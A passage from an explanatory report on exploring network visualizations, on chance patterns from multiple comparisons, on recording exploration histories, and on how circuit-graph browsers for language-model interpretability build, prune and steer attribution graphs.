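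Some kinds of interaction were much more useful than others. Wootton and colleagues saw people pan and zoom 16 times, but only one of those uses revealed something that would have been hard to find otherwise. Highlighting the same cases across charts was common in the charts people used most. Highlighting also reduced errors in Federico and Miksch's experiment on changing networks, so it may be a better feature to build first than panning and zooming.

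He et al. studied how people's actions relate to the quality of their insights as 14 participants explored a matrix of cancer drugs, mutations and tumors with 20,887 relations. People who explored more entities tended to have more unexpected insights, while opening the details of a relation was associated with more valuable ones. Using knowledge of the field to guide exploration also seemed to help. These are mostly correlations, and a person who knows the field may both open more details and notice more. Still, the results suggest that wandering can produce surprises, and that making good use of them takes some expertise.

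### Where people get stuck

People can't gain much insight from a display they don't know how to read. *Does This Have a Particular Meaning?* (Shu, Pister and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by AlKadi and colleagues that identified eight barriers to exploring networks visually, including difficulty interpreting visual patterns and trusting a display. In another study it cites, most visitors to a science museum struggled to explain how to interpret node-link diagrams.

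Shu and colleagues first asked four people to describe network drawings. They mostly marked clusters, highly connected nodes and heavy edges. One person saw an insect-like shape in a matrix and asked whether it meant anything, which was a fair question because some shapes in a matrix come only from the order of its rows and columns.

Delay also hinders exploration. In an experiment by Liu and Heer (2014), adding half a second to a display's response time led people to do less, cover less of the data, and make observations and form hypotheses less often. People who started with the slow version did worse later with the fast one. Van Ham and Perer's browser for court cases took up to three seconds to produce a view, so its users may have explored less than they would have with a faster browser.

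Shu and colleagues built Pattern Explainer to help people read unfamiliar network drawings. The user draws a box or loop around anything that looks interesting, and the program searches that part of the network for known patterns, such as hubs (nodes with many edges) and cliques (groups in which every node connects to every other). It then explains each pattern in words and pictures and shows other examples in the same network. If it finds no known pattern, it displays a message that the shape is probably an accident of the layout.

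In the main test, 20 people who knew little or nothing about matrices trained for 15 minutes on a network of 77 characters from *Les Misérables*. Ten used Pattern Explainer and ten used a cheat sheet, a static page with a generic picture and description of each pattern. Then, without help, they marked as many patterns as they could in three new matrices, which contained 45 patterns in all. They had two minutes for each matrix.

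| Average per person | Pattern Explainer | Cheat sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns reported | 30.8 | 18.5 |
| Correct | 21.8 | 9.7 |
| Wrong | 9.0 | 8.8 |

The people who had used Pattern Explainer found more than twice as many patterns and made about the same number of mistakes. This is one of the few direct comparisons between interactive and static help with reading networks. Because everyone took the test on static pictures, the result also shows that interactive training can improve how people read static figures, at least for a few minutes.

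But the two groups differed in more than interaction. Pattern Explainer could mark every known pattern in the training network, so people could check their guesses, while the cheat sheet showed only generic examples. A static sheet with the patterns marked on the *Les Misérables* matrix might have removed much of the difference between the groups. Even with Pattern Explainer, 29% of the patterns people reported were wrong.

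In an earlier study with 12 people, ten preferred Pattern Explainer to the cheat sheet. The other two wanted more control or structure in how they learned. Several people worried that they would rely on the program and forget the patterns without it.

### How chance patterns accumulate

Someone who reads a display perfectly may still find meaningless patterns. Koonchanok and colleagues (2023) point out that every new way of slicing and plotting data is another opportunity for noise to look like a finding, and that tools built for quick exploration can make this worse. Shorter delays, which help people make more observations, may therefore also lead to more false ones.

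In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) had people explore synthetic data, so the researchers knew which patterns were real. Over 60% of the insights people reported were false.

*Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics*, a set of course slides by Garg and Wang (2022), describes the experiment in more detail. The data were about shopping and sleep, and the number of variable pairs with a real, built-in correlation was half the number of variables. The shopping data had 12 variables, so only six of the 66 possible pairs had such a correlation. People reported an average of 5.5 insights each. The researchers used recordings, eye-tracking and later interviews to count the comparisons that people had made but not reported, and found about 22 more per person.

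In the earlier example, an author who looked through 20 subfields, each with a 5% chance of showing a striking pattern by accident, had a 64% chance of finding at least one. At the same rate, someone who made 28 comparisons where no real patterns existed would have a 76% chance of finding at least one false pattern, and would find 1.4 on average.

But 60% of 5.5 insights is 3.3, so people reported more than twice as many false patterns as this predicts. The number of comparisons can't fully explain the difference, so people must also have accepted patterns too weak to pass an ordinary statistical test. The follow-up analysis supports this. When the researchers tested each reported insight on the same data, only 11% of those that passed were false, even though the test made no allowance for the other comparisons.

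Wandering makes the problem worse if people look in the most promising places first. Suppose a fraud analyst opens 200 views of a payment network, and a real pattern appears in four of the first 20 but in only two of the remaining 180. The analyst notices 80% of the real patterns, and 5% of the other views look suspicious by chance. On average, the first 20 views produce about three real findings and one false one, while the remaining 180 produce about two real findings and nine false ones.

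| Views opened | Views with a real pattern | Real patterns noticed | False patterns noticed | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 200 | 6 | 4.8 | 9.7 | 67% |

As an exploration goes on, a larger share of the patterns the analyst finds are false, even though the analyst is as careful as at the start. Fewer real patterns remain to be found, while false ones keep appearing at the same rate.

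In the biology experiment, only two of the 30 participants reported incorrect insights, but this result isn't directly comparable with the figure of over 60% because the researchers defined "incorrect" differently. Saraiya and colleagues counted an insight as incorrect if the person had misread the display. Zgraggen and colleagues also counted patterns that people had read correctly but that wouldn't appear in new data from the same source. By that standard, some of the insights in the biology experiment were probably false too.

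Which standard applies to a network depends on the claim. If the 10,000 papers are the whole collection, a count of 133 citations between genetics and statistics has no sampling error. But if a reader concludes that geneticists are turning to statistics, the pattern has to hold beyond those papers. Zgraggen and colleagues used charts of tabular data in their experiment, so their figure of 60% may not apply to networks.

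### Checking what exploration turns up

The simplest remedy is to explore one set of data and test the findings on another. According to Garg and Wang, only 4.6% of the insights that passed a test on new data were false. But new data can be expensive, and a network is hard to split. If a researcher set aside half of the 10,000 papers at random, about 15,000 of the 30,000 citations would connect papers in different halves, leaving about 7,500 within each half. A split by time keeps more of the structure. An analyst could explore the payments from March and test the findings on April's, although a real fraud might have ended by then.

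Another remedy is to use the same data but set a stricter standard for each extra comparison. Zgraggen and colleagues found that this worked about as well as new data if they included the comparisons people hadn't reported. The share of false insights among those that passed was 6%. They used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks the results by p-value, the probability of a pattern at least that strong if only chance is at work. With m comparisons, it finds the largest k for which

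p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k / m,

where p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest p-value, and accepts the first k results.

Suppose an analyst reports five patterns with p-values of 0.001, 0.003, 0.005, 0.02 and 0.04. If those were the only comparisons, m is 5 and the procedure accepts all five, because the largest p-value, 0.04, is below its limit of 0.05. If the analyst also made 23 comparisons that showed nothing, m is 28, the limits for the first five results drop to about 0.002, 0.004, 0.005, 0.007 and 0.009, and only the first three patterns pass. A reader can make this correction only if someone has counted the other 23 comparisons, which in the experiment required eye-tracking and interviews.

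Better displays can prevent some false discoveries. In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) paid people to make careful decisions about many comparisons at once and tested different ways of showing uncertainty. Some displays led to fewer false discoveries than making no correction, but people still didn't do as well as a statistical procedure. Designers could show readers how uncertain each edge is, but shouldn't expect this to replace a test.

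Guidance can keep people from wandering into parts of the network where there is little to find. One user of Pattern Explainer said it led to a place "that I would never consider looking". But a program that searches the whole network makes so many comparisons that some of the patterns it finds will be accidents. Pattern Explainer counts a group as a clique if it has at least five nodes. In a random network of 53 nodes (two of the test matrices were about this size), if each pair of nodes has a 20% chance of an edge, the expected number of groups of five with every pair connected is about 0.3. At 30%, it is about 17. A program could guard against this by comparing the real network with random ones of the same density and highlighting only the patterns that are more common in the real one.

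An experiment is usually the strongest check on a pattern found by exploring. One participant in the biology study noticed a regular cycle in the activity of some genes, thought of several explanations and said further experiments were needed to isolate it. Interpretability researchers can change a feature inside a language model and see whether the output changes. A fraud analyst can't rerun past transactions, but can ask the bank for records that weren't in the network.

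Whether wandering is worthwhile then depends on how long these checks take. Suppose the fraud analyst needs a day to check each suspicious pattern. Stopping after 20 views gives 4 patterns to check, of which 3.2 are real, or 1.25 days for each real one. The other 180 views add 10.5 days of checking and 1.6 real patterns, or about 6.6 days for each real one. That could still be worthwhile if one of those patterns is a $200,000 fraud that nobody had thought to look for.

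## Whether an exploration can be recorded and checked by others

Correcting for chance patterns requires knowing how many comparisons an analyst made, but people who explore by clicking rarely keep count. An analyst can describe a statistical test in a methods section or publish code, but one who opened 200 views of a payment network usually has only a few screenshots and a memory of what seemed important. In *Trrack*, Cutler, Gadhave and Lex also note that computational notebooks are much easier to reproduce than interactive displays.

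The usual way to make an exploration checkable is to record its history, also called provenance, which consists of the steps that led to a view or finding. Visualization Design Lab (2020), the University of Utah group behind the Trrack software, considers this tracking critical for reproducible analysis. But a log of views gives only a rough count of comparisons, because an analyst can make 20 comparisons within one view, or none.

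### What a record can contain

*Characterizing Provenance in Visualization and Data Analysis* (Ragan, Endert and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 50 papers and found five kinds of history. The table applies these five kinds to the analyst who traced $200,000 from account A to account B.

| Kind | Example | How a program can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The March payments, with duplicates removed | Save the data, or its version and every change to it |
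| Visualization | The drawing of A, B, C and the 40 accounts | Save a picture or the settings that produced it |
| Interaction | "Hide payments below $10,000" | Log the action |
| Insight | "Most of B's money came from A" | Ask the analyst for a note |
| Rationale | "C's payment is too small to explain B's total" | Ask for a note, or infer it from the log |

An analyst's reasons are the hardest part of an exploration to record. Analysts have insights only occasionally but reason all the time, and stopping to write everything down would interrupt their work. Ragan and colleagues doubt that a complete record is possible, but they cite a study by Dou and colleagues in which people recovered much of an analyst's reasoning from logs alone. In Ragan and colleagues' experience, this is easiest when the analyst follows a normal sequence of steps, so notes are most valuable where the analyst does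 something unexpected.

"Characterizing Provenance in Visualization and Data Analysis" lists six purposes for keeping a history of an analysis: remembering it, repeating it, undoing mistakes, working with colleagues, presenting results and studying how people analyze data. These purposes require different records. Undoing a mistake requires only the last few actions, while repeating an analysis requires all of the actions and the original data.

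A program that saves a view can easily lose the data behind it. In *Graphical Histories for Visualization*, Heer, Mackinlay and colleagues (2008) added a history of past views to Tableau, a commercial program for charting databases. By default, these views update when the database changes. If a bank corrects its March records in May, a view saved in April will show the corrected figures, and a reader can't tell what the analyst originally saw. Users can prevent this by saving an extract of the data.

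### Five steps and a dead end

Suppose the fraud analyst starts from the whole network (view 0) and takes five steps:

1. Show only B and the accounts that paid it (view 1).
2. Hide payments below $10,000 (view 2). Only C's $50,000 is left, which can't explain the $250,000 that B received, so the analyst goes back to view 1.
3. Add the accounts that paid B's payers (view 3).
4. Merge the 40 accounts that passed on A's money (view 4).
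5. Hide everything except A, B, C and the merged node (view 5).

Ordinary undo does not preserve abandoned routes. If an analyst moves from view 1 to view 2, undoes that step and then moves to view 3, the program clears its redo list and view 2 is lost. A branching history keeps both routes as a tree, with view 2 on one branch from view 1 and views 3, 4 and 5 on the other.

A program can record an exploration by storing every view in full, or by storing one view and the changes that produced the others. Trrack stores only how each view differs from the last one it saved in full, and saves another full view when the differences grow too large. If a full view takes 200 kilobytes and each step changes one kilobyte of it, the first step after a full save takes about one kilobyte to store instead of 200.

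| Method | Space for all six views | What it takes to reopen view 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full views | 1,200 KB | Load view 5 |
| Changes | 205 KB | Load view 0 and apply steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 |
| Differences from the last full view | 212 KB | Load view 0 and apply one 4 KB difference |

Storing changes saves the most space but makes editing harder. If step 4 creates a merged node that step 5 uses, deleting step 4 breaks step 5, whereas deleting a stored view leaves the others intact. But an analyst can apply a list of changes to April's payments, which a set of finished views doesn't allow. Trrack's developers haven't settled the choice either, since a branch of its code records actions instead.

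### Keeping or deleting the dead ends

VisTrails, an early system for scientific visualization, keeps a full record of an exploration. *Managing Rapidly-Evolving Scientific Workflows*, by Freire, Silva and colleagues, describes the problem VisTrails was meant to solve. Specialists planning radiation treatment for one cancer patient often created a few hundred files of images and the workflows behind them (the chains of programs and settings that turn a scan into a picture). They kept track of these with file names and pages of handwritten notes.

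VisTrails stores each change to the workflow in a tree and never deletes or alters a version. Users can compare two versions, or run one workflow with several values of a setting and see the results side by side. A reviewer of the fraud case could use such a feature to check the conclusion at cutoffs of $1,000, $5,000 and $10,000. Freire, Koop and colleagues explain in *VisTrails* that the system can also manage the data files, so the record still points to the right data after someone moves the files.

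Keeping everything produces a long history, and Heer and colleagues wanted one that analysts could scan quickly. Their design shows a row of small pictures of earlier views. Pressing undo removes the latest picture, and if the user then does something new, the program deletes that view for good. The fraud analyst who used undo to leave view 2 would therefore lose it, but could have kept it by clicking on the picture of view 1 instead.

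They based this rule on logs from 36 Tableau users, who pressed undo 1,023 times and redo only 82 times. This is good evidence that analysts rarely want their abandoned views back. But a reviewer might well want them, to see what the analyst tried and rejected.

Deleting undone views also saved little space, so the program could have kept them. Heer and colleagues estimated that their methods would remove or combine 10,740 of 17,401 views (62%), but only 941 of these were undone views. The rest came from combining runs of similar actions, such as several formatting changes in a row. Without the deletions, the history would still have shrunk by 56%.

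Combining actions can also hide how many comparisons an analyst made. The program groups filter changes made less than 30 seconds apart, so an analyst who tries 12 cutoffs in two minutes leaves one picture in the row. Someone counting the comparisons would need the full log.

### From exploration to story and back

*From Visual Exploration to Storytelling and Back Again* (Gratzl, Lex and colleagues, 2016) describes CLUE, a system that records every action in an analysis, including those that led nowhere, as a branching history. Readers of a published figure don't want to go through every view, so the analyst can make a short story by picking views from this history, putting them in order and adding captions and arrows. Readers can step through the story, open the analysis at any point and continue on a branch of their own.

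This resembles a martini-glass story, but it gives readers the author's actual route as well as the data. In the fraud case, a reader could see that the analyst had tried the $10,000 cutoff and why it failed. The history can become a large network too, and CLUE uses a degree-of-interest score to decide whether to show each view as a dot, an icon, a label or a small picture.

Gratzl and colleagues tested CLUE by rebuilding part of a published analysis of cancer subtypes, and reproduced two of its supplementary figures. They worked from the captions, a video and data that the original researchers had supplied. Some of Gratzl's team had also worked on the original study, so the test was easier for them than it would be for an outsider. The video showed only the finished story, so they couldn't recover the original dead ends. To record those, a system like CLUE has to be running during the first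 exploration.

CLUE doesn't record the version of the data or the software, which Gratzl and colleagues say a truly reproducible history would need. It reopens a view by repeating the actions that led to it, so it also needs a working copy of the program. Phovea, the project that published CLUE's code, has since archived it and directs users to a successor. Authors should probably also save a picture of each important view, because a static figure can still be opened when the software no longer runs, as happened with Flash graphics.

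### Whether the records help anyone

Most of this work shows that a program can keep a history but doesn't show that anyone benefits from it. Heer and colleagues collected their logs before users had the row of pictures, and Gratzl and colleagues describe two examples but no user study. Cutler and colleagues used Trrack to log an online experiment with 128 participants, which shows that Trrack can record many sessions.

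The best evidence concerns people's memory of their own work. In *Evaluating How Level of Detail of Visual History Affects Process Memory*, Ragan, Goodall and Tung (2015) had 43 interns at a research laboratory search 100 documents for a link between arms dealing and the spread of a disease. The interns explained the steps they had taken after 40 minutes, and again about a week later. Some could see their final workspace while explaining, and others saw a blank screen. Two raters compared each account with recordings of the session and scored it out of 10.

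| On the screen during the explanation | Same day | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| The full workspace | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Only headings, highlighted text and notes | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Nothing | 5.1 | 3.9 |

A fourth group saw the workspace with all its text removed. They remembered the main themes better than the blank-screen group on the same day, but a week later the difference was no longer significant.

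The aid in this experiment was a single still picture, so the result supports saving the final view more than recording every step. The interns also couldn't keep notes on paper, which might have helped as much as the picture did. The raters were better at judging what people had done than why they had done it.

Evidence that fuller records help users is mixed. Ragan and colleagues cite an experiment by Groth and Streefkerk in which people inspected 3D molecules with no history, with undo and redo, or with a tree of earlier views. Performance and confidence did not differ significantly across the three conditions. They also cite a study by Park and Furuta in which people who could browse old screenshots resumed an interrupted task faster after a day or two.

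Histories may help more when a second person takes over. In one experiment, people who could see which parts of a dataset a collaborator had paid little attention to were much more likely to explore those parts. Del Rio and da Silva came closer to testing whether a record helps people check a result. Most scientists completed their analysis tasks when they had a display of the sources and steps behind a map, and far fewer succeeded without it. However, the display showed the steps of a computer workflow rather than a person's search.

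None of these experiments shows whether a branching record of someone's clicks helps a reviewer find a mistake in that person's conclusion. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same faulty figure and showing only one group the record of how it was made.

### What a shared circuit graph leaves out

Trrack lets analysts share a single view by copying the web address, or export the whole history. People who study attribution graphs can usually share only a single view. Many of them use Neuronpedia, a website for generating and browsing these graphs. Its users can share a graph, or the part they have selected, by copying its address, and can save a selection to load later (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*).

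The file format in Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* shows what such a graph can preserve.

| Part of the investigation | Place in the format |
|---|---|
| Prompt, model, nodes and edges | Required |
| A label for each node | Required |
| Pinned nodes (those the researcher selected), supernodes and the node last clicked | Optional |
| Pruning thresholds and the version of the program that made the graph | Optional |
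| Order in which the researcher inspected nodes | None |
| Nodes the researcher inspected and rejected | None |
| Earlier labels and groupings | None |

A link can therefore reproduce the researcher's final selection well. A colleague can open the same graph, look inside each supernode and disagree with a label. If the graph includes the pruning thresholds, the colleague also knows how much the program pruned. For example, a node threshold of 0.8 keeps the fewest nodes that together account for 80% of the estimated influence. But an uploaded graph can be valid without the thresholds, so readers may not have this information.

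The format has an optional description in which a researcher could explain the groups, but no separate place for the reason behind each group. It also has no place for the results of experiments, although Neuronpedia lets users test a proposed circuit by strengthening or weakening its features. Unless the researcher wrote down which features they changed and by how much, a colleague repeating the test has to guess.

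The evidence for a label can also change after someone shares the graph, because the file points to descriptions and example passages stored elsewhere. In 2025, Neuronpedia adopted a new automatic method for describing features in some layers of Gemma-2 2B. The description of one feature changed from a mix of locations, political words and code to "cities". Someone who opened an old link after the change could see a different description from the one the researcher had relied on.

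The lack of a record of the search is the larger problem for anyone checking a circuit. Suppose a researcher opens 120 features and pins 15. Readers see the 15, but can't tell whether the other 105 were irrelevant, too unclear to label or inconsistent with the explanation. To find out, readers would have to inspect all 105 again, and they don't know which features those were.

A list of all 120 features the researcher opened would be small enough to include. At 100 bytes per feature, it would take 12 kilobytes, while Neuronpedia's graph for the tiny prompt "1 2" takes about two megabytes and, according to Neuronpedia, some graphs exceed 100 megabytes. The researcher would still have to give a reason for each rejected feature, but one word would often be enough. A reader could then go straight to the features marked "contradicts".

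## How circuit-graph browsers work

A program builds the graph and discards most of it before a researcher opens any of those 120 features. Both steps limit what anyone can find in the browser.

### From a model to a graph

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' output from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They used these features as nodes instead of the MLPs' individual neurons because they thought that neurons too often mix unrelated concepts.

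Anthropic researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input from one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. A concept that persists through ten layers can then be one node in the graph instead of ten. The largest transcoder they trained for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Only about a hundred features are active at each token.

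Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a rough copy of the original model, called a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of tests, which excluded tokens that were easy for the original to predict. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors on the prompt under study back in as separate error nodes. They also freeze attention, copying from the original model how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may do so by different steps.

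With attention and a few scaling factors frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, so doubling the activity of the source doubles the effect. The weight of the edge from source s to target t is

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t),

where a(s) is the activity of the source on this prompt and w(s → t) is the amount that each unit of that activity adds to the target's input. Suppose a feature for the word "Dallas" has an activity of 5, and each unit adds 0.6 to the input of a Texas feature. The edge between them has a weight of 3. If the other edges into the Texas feature have weights of 2 and −1, its total input is 4.

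The edges into a feature add up to its input, but a feature also has a threshold below which it stays off. If the threshold in the example is 2, removing the Dallas feature leaves an input of 1, which switches the Texas feature off. Removing the Dallas feature then has a larger effect than you would expect from its edge weight of 3.

Besides features and error nodes, the graph contains the tokens of the prompt and the most likely output tokens. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a reader cannot trace a path back past one. In *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a report by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) say that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

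Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that "National" matters mainly by directing attention, which their method doesn't explain.

### Pruning, step by step

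The default settings for pruning typically cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, while the graph explains about 20% less of the model's behavior. A graph of 5,000 nodes and 10 million edges would shrink to 500 nodes and 20,000 edges. The program works in four steps:

1. It ignores the signs of the edges and divides each edge by the sum of all edges into the same node. The inputs to every node then add up to 1.
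2. It calculates each node's influence on the output by multiplying these shares along every path to the output and adding up the results.
3. It ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total, usually 80%.
4. It scores each remaining edge by its share multiplied by the influence of the node it leads to, and keeps the top edges in the same way, usually up to 98%.

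The program doesn't have to list the paths one by one. If M is the matrix of shares, the sum over paths of every length is

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. If there are several likely output tokens, the program weights the influence on each by its probability.

Pruning can keep a node but remove its main route to the output, as a toy graph shows. The output gets 0.7 of its input from A and 0.3 from B. A gets 0.9 of its input from C and 0.1 from D, and B gets all of its input from D. C and D have no inputs.

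| Node | Sum over paths to the output | Influence | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.70 | 35% |
| C | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 | 66.5% |
| D | 0.1 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3 | 0.37 | 85% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.30 | 100% |

With an 80% cutoff, the program keeps A, C and D and drops B. But 0.30 of D's influence of 0.37 went through B. The only route left from D runs through A and carries 0.07, so readers can't see why D was worth keeping. (The pseudocode in *Circuit Tracing* stops just before the cutoff instead of just after it, so it would drop D as well. In a graph with hundreds of nodes, this makes a difference of one node.)

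The program then recalculates the shares in the smaller graph, which hides the loss further. A is now the output's only input, so its share rises from 0.7 to 1. The three remaining edges then score 1, 0.9 and 0.1. A 98% cutoff keeps them all, but a 90% cutoff would remove the edge from D to A and leave D unconnected. Labeling the output "70%", the share of its input still in the drawing, would reveal the loss.

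Even so, pruning handles many small effects better than a filter that tests each edge separately. In the banking example, account A has an influence of 0.8 on account B, account C has 0.2, and each of the 40 accounts between A and B has 0.02. An 80% cutoff keeps A, C and 22 of the 40. A reader would correctly see A as the main source of B's money, although the visible payments would total only $110,000 of the $200,000.

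The program ignores signs, so it treats a feature that works against the answer just like one that promotes it. If a node's inputs are 5, −4 and 1, their shares are 50%, 40% and 10%. This is sensible, since strong opposing features are worth knowing about, but readers have to check each edge's sign before describing its effect.

Ameisen and colleagues chose their cutoffs by hand and call them arbitrary. The influence score has some support. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured how much the output changed. Influence predicted the change better than a feature's activity or its direct edge to the output. They also compared the graph's estimates of how strongly features influence one another with the effects of removing them, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The graph is therefore a fairly good guide to the model, but many individual edges could be wrong.

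Some selection happens even before pruning. *circuit-tracer*, the public software for making these graphs, includes at most 7,500 feature nodes in a graph by default, according to its PyPI page. At a hundred active features per token, a prompt of 75 tokens would reach that limit. Researchers can also make a transcoder use fewer features. In tests on GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found it best to train a transcoder with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then prune the rest.

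### Reading the Dallas graph

The best-known attribution graph is for the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a good model completes with "Austin". A model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorized a direct link from Dallas to Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the companion to *Circuit Tracing*, reported that the model it studied used Texas as an intermediate step.

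Anyone can now examine a similar graph for Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making such graphs, together with a browser on Neuronpedia. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the software and the browser's four panes. One pane shows the whole pruned graph, another lists the selected node's strongest connections, a third describes the selected feature, and the last shows the circuit the reader is building.

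In the main pane, each column is a token of the prompt and each row is a layer, with the output at the top. A reader who clicks on "Austin" sees a list of the nodes that contribute most to it. Some are features above the last word, "is", that promote the names of capital cities. Clicking on a contributor brings up its own list, so the reader can work backward to the words "capital", "state" and "Dallas".

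For each feature a reader visits, the feature pane shows passages where the feature was especially active and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. Ameisen and colleagues found features near the beginning and end of a model easiest to label, because they usually respond to or promote particular words. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so a reader may also have to look at what they connect to.

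The reader pins promising nodes by clicking on them while holding the Control key, which copies them to the circuit pane. Holding the G key and clicking on several pinned nodes merges them into a supernode. The annotated graph that Hanna and colleagues link to has 26 pinned nodes, made up of 22 features, three words from the prompt and the answer. Nineteen of the features are in supernodes:

| Supernode | Features | Word in the prompt |
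|---|---|---|
| Capital | 5 | "capital" |
| State | 2 | "state" |
| Texas | 6 | "Dallas" |
| Capital cities, or "say a capital city" | 4 | "is" |
| Preposition followed by a place name | 2 | "is" |

The finished circuit has 12 boxes, including the three ungrouped features, the three words and the answer. One of the Texas features is active at both "Dallas" and "is", so it appears twice, once inside the supernode and once on its own. The link also opens the graph with a cutoff of 60% instead of the default 80%, so readers start with fewer nodes.

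Lindsey and colleagues found that Gemma-2 2B uses both the chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin and shortcuts that run straight from Dallas to Austin. A drawing that showed only the chain would therefore be misleading.

### What holds a supernode together

Ameisen and colleagues group features by the role they play on one prompt, even if the features behave differently on other prompts. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. The argument for including it is that it contributes to the same result as its neighbors on this prompt. Readers who open the supernode may still reasonably object, and its label doesn't reliably describe what each feature does in general.

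People who group features into a supernode mostly want those features to promote each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction, because grouping can otherwise create false paths. For example, if "Dallas" connects to the early features in a Texas supernode and the late ones connect to "Austin", the path from "Dallas" to "Austin" is real only if the early features promote the late ones.

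An edge between two supernodes is an average of shares, not a sum of weights. For each feature in the target group, the program adds up the share of its input that comes from the source group. It then averages these shares, giving more weight to features that take more of their input from outside their own group. Suppose one Texas feature takes 80% of its input from outside the group, including 60% from "Dallas", and another takes 20% from outside, including 10% from "Dallas". The edge is

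(0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.50,

compared with a simple average of 0.35. The weighting makes sense because the second feature mostly passes on what it gets from its own group. But readers who see "0.50" can't tell that "Dallas" supplies only a tenth of one feature's input.

Grouping is slow. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) still relied on human experts to find and label circuits in a model that handles images and text. However, *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* reports a program that recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals.

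### Testing the circuit

A reader who has pinned at least one node can press "Steer" to strengthen or weaken features and see how the answer changes. Lin (2025) demonstrates this on the Dallas graph in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*.

| Change to the model | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "capital" supernode | Texas |
| Suppress the "Texas" supernode | Albany |
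| Add a California feature | Sacramento |

The answers fit the proposed circuit well. Without "capital", the model still finds the state. Without "Texas", it still names a state capital, but New York's instead of Texas's. Lin calls this strong evidence but not proof.

Hanna and colleagues measured a similar change. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set California features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original value. Before the change, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. Afterward, "Sacramento" led with 30% and "Austin" had 9%. (The chart with these figures words the prompt slightly differently, as "The state containing Dallas has its capital in".)

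A factor of ten is a large intervention, so it shows that these features can control the answer, but not that they contribute that much without intervention. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they choose such strengths by trial and error, and that setting a feature to zero is often not enough to change the output. They suspect that their experiments capture each mechanism only partly. In the acronym example, reversing a supernode that promotes a second letter "A" had only a minor effect on the answer, but a clear one at five times that strength. Because a test that fails at one strength may succeed at another, researchers have good reason to publish every strength they tried.

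Some of the agreement between graphs and tests is also nearly automatic. If attention stays frozen, changing a feature almost has to change the features it directly feeds, because the program calculated those edges from the same linear effects. Effects further along the path are more informative. For example, if the graph shows that A promotes B, B promotes C, and C promotes the answer, then the effects of suppressing A on C and the answer test the graph better than the effect on B.

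An attribution graph covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an "execution trace", a record of one run of a program. It can show how a model got from "Dallas" to "Austin", but not how the model stores facts about states in general.

### Three starting points in one window

The browser combines all three approaches to where a reader should start. The main pane is an overview in which a node's position means more than it does in a force-directed drawing. For example, an empty area above the word "containing" shows that no feature passed the cutoff at that word and those layers. The overview works best for short prompts. For prompts of more than 16 tokens, Neuronpedia offers an "Expand" button that spreads out the columns and lets the reader scroll sideways. This makes nodes easier to select but pushes part of the overview off the screen.

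However, this overview only covers why the model produced this output after this prompt. Pruning resembles a degree-of-interest score whose focus is always the output. When a reader clicks on a Texas feature, the list of connections changes, but the program doesn't prune the graph again with Texas as the focus. A feature that mattered a lot for "Texas" but little for "Austin" may already have been pruned. A reader who wants to know what activated the Texas feature should therefore first loosen the cutoff or build a graph with more nodes.

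The list of connections lets readers start from a node and expand outward. They also don't have to trace lines by eye, which people do badly in dense networks. The feature pane provides details on demand, but it shows only one feature at a time. A reader deciding whether two features are similar enough to group has to remember the first while reading about the second.

In the circuit pane, a reader can make the kind of fixed figure an author would publish while the full graph stays open beside it. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* opens with the Dallas graph already selected, so many newcomers probably see someone else's annotated circuit before they make their own.

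Steering goes beyond all three positions because the reader can change the model as well as the picture. It comes close to what Bret Victor wanted from explorable explanations, but readers test the author's explanation on the language model itself rather than on a model the author wrote.

### Newer tools and attention

Tools from 2026 differ most in what they treat as a node and in how they handle attention.

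| | Neuronpedia | CLT-Forge | CircuitKIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Features | Features | Attention heads, MLPs or neurons |
| Attention | Usually frozen, traced for one Qwen model | Frozen | Heads appear as nodes |
| Changing the drawing | Pin nodes and group them | Group nodes and connect the groups | Add, remove or switch off nodes and edges |
| Format | Website | Python program | Web page in a single file, among others |

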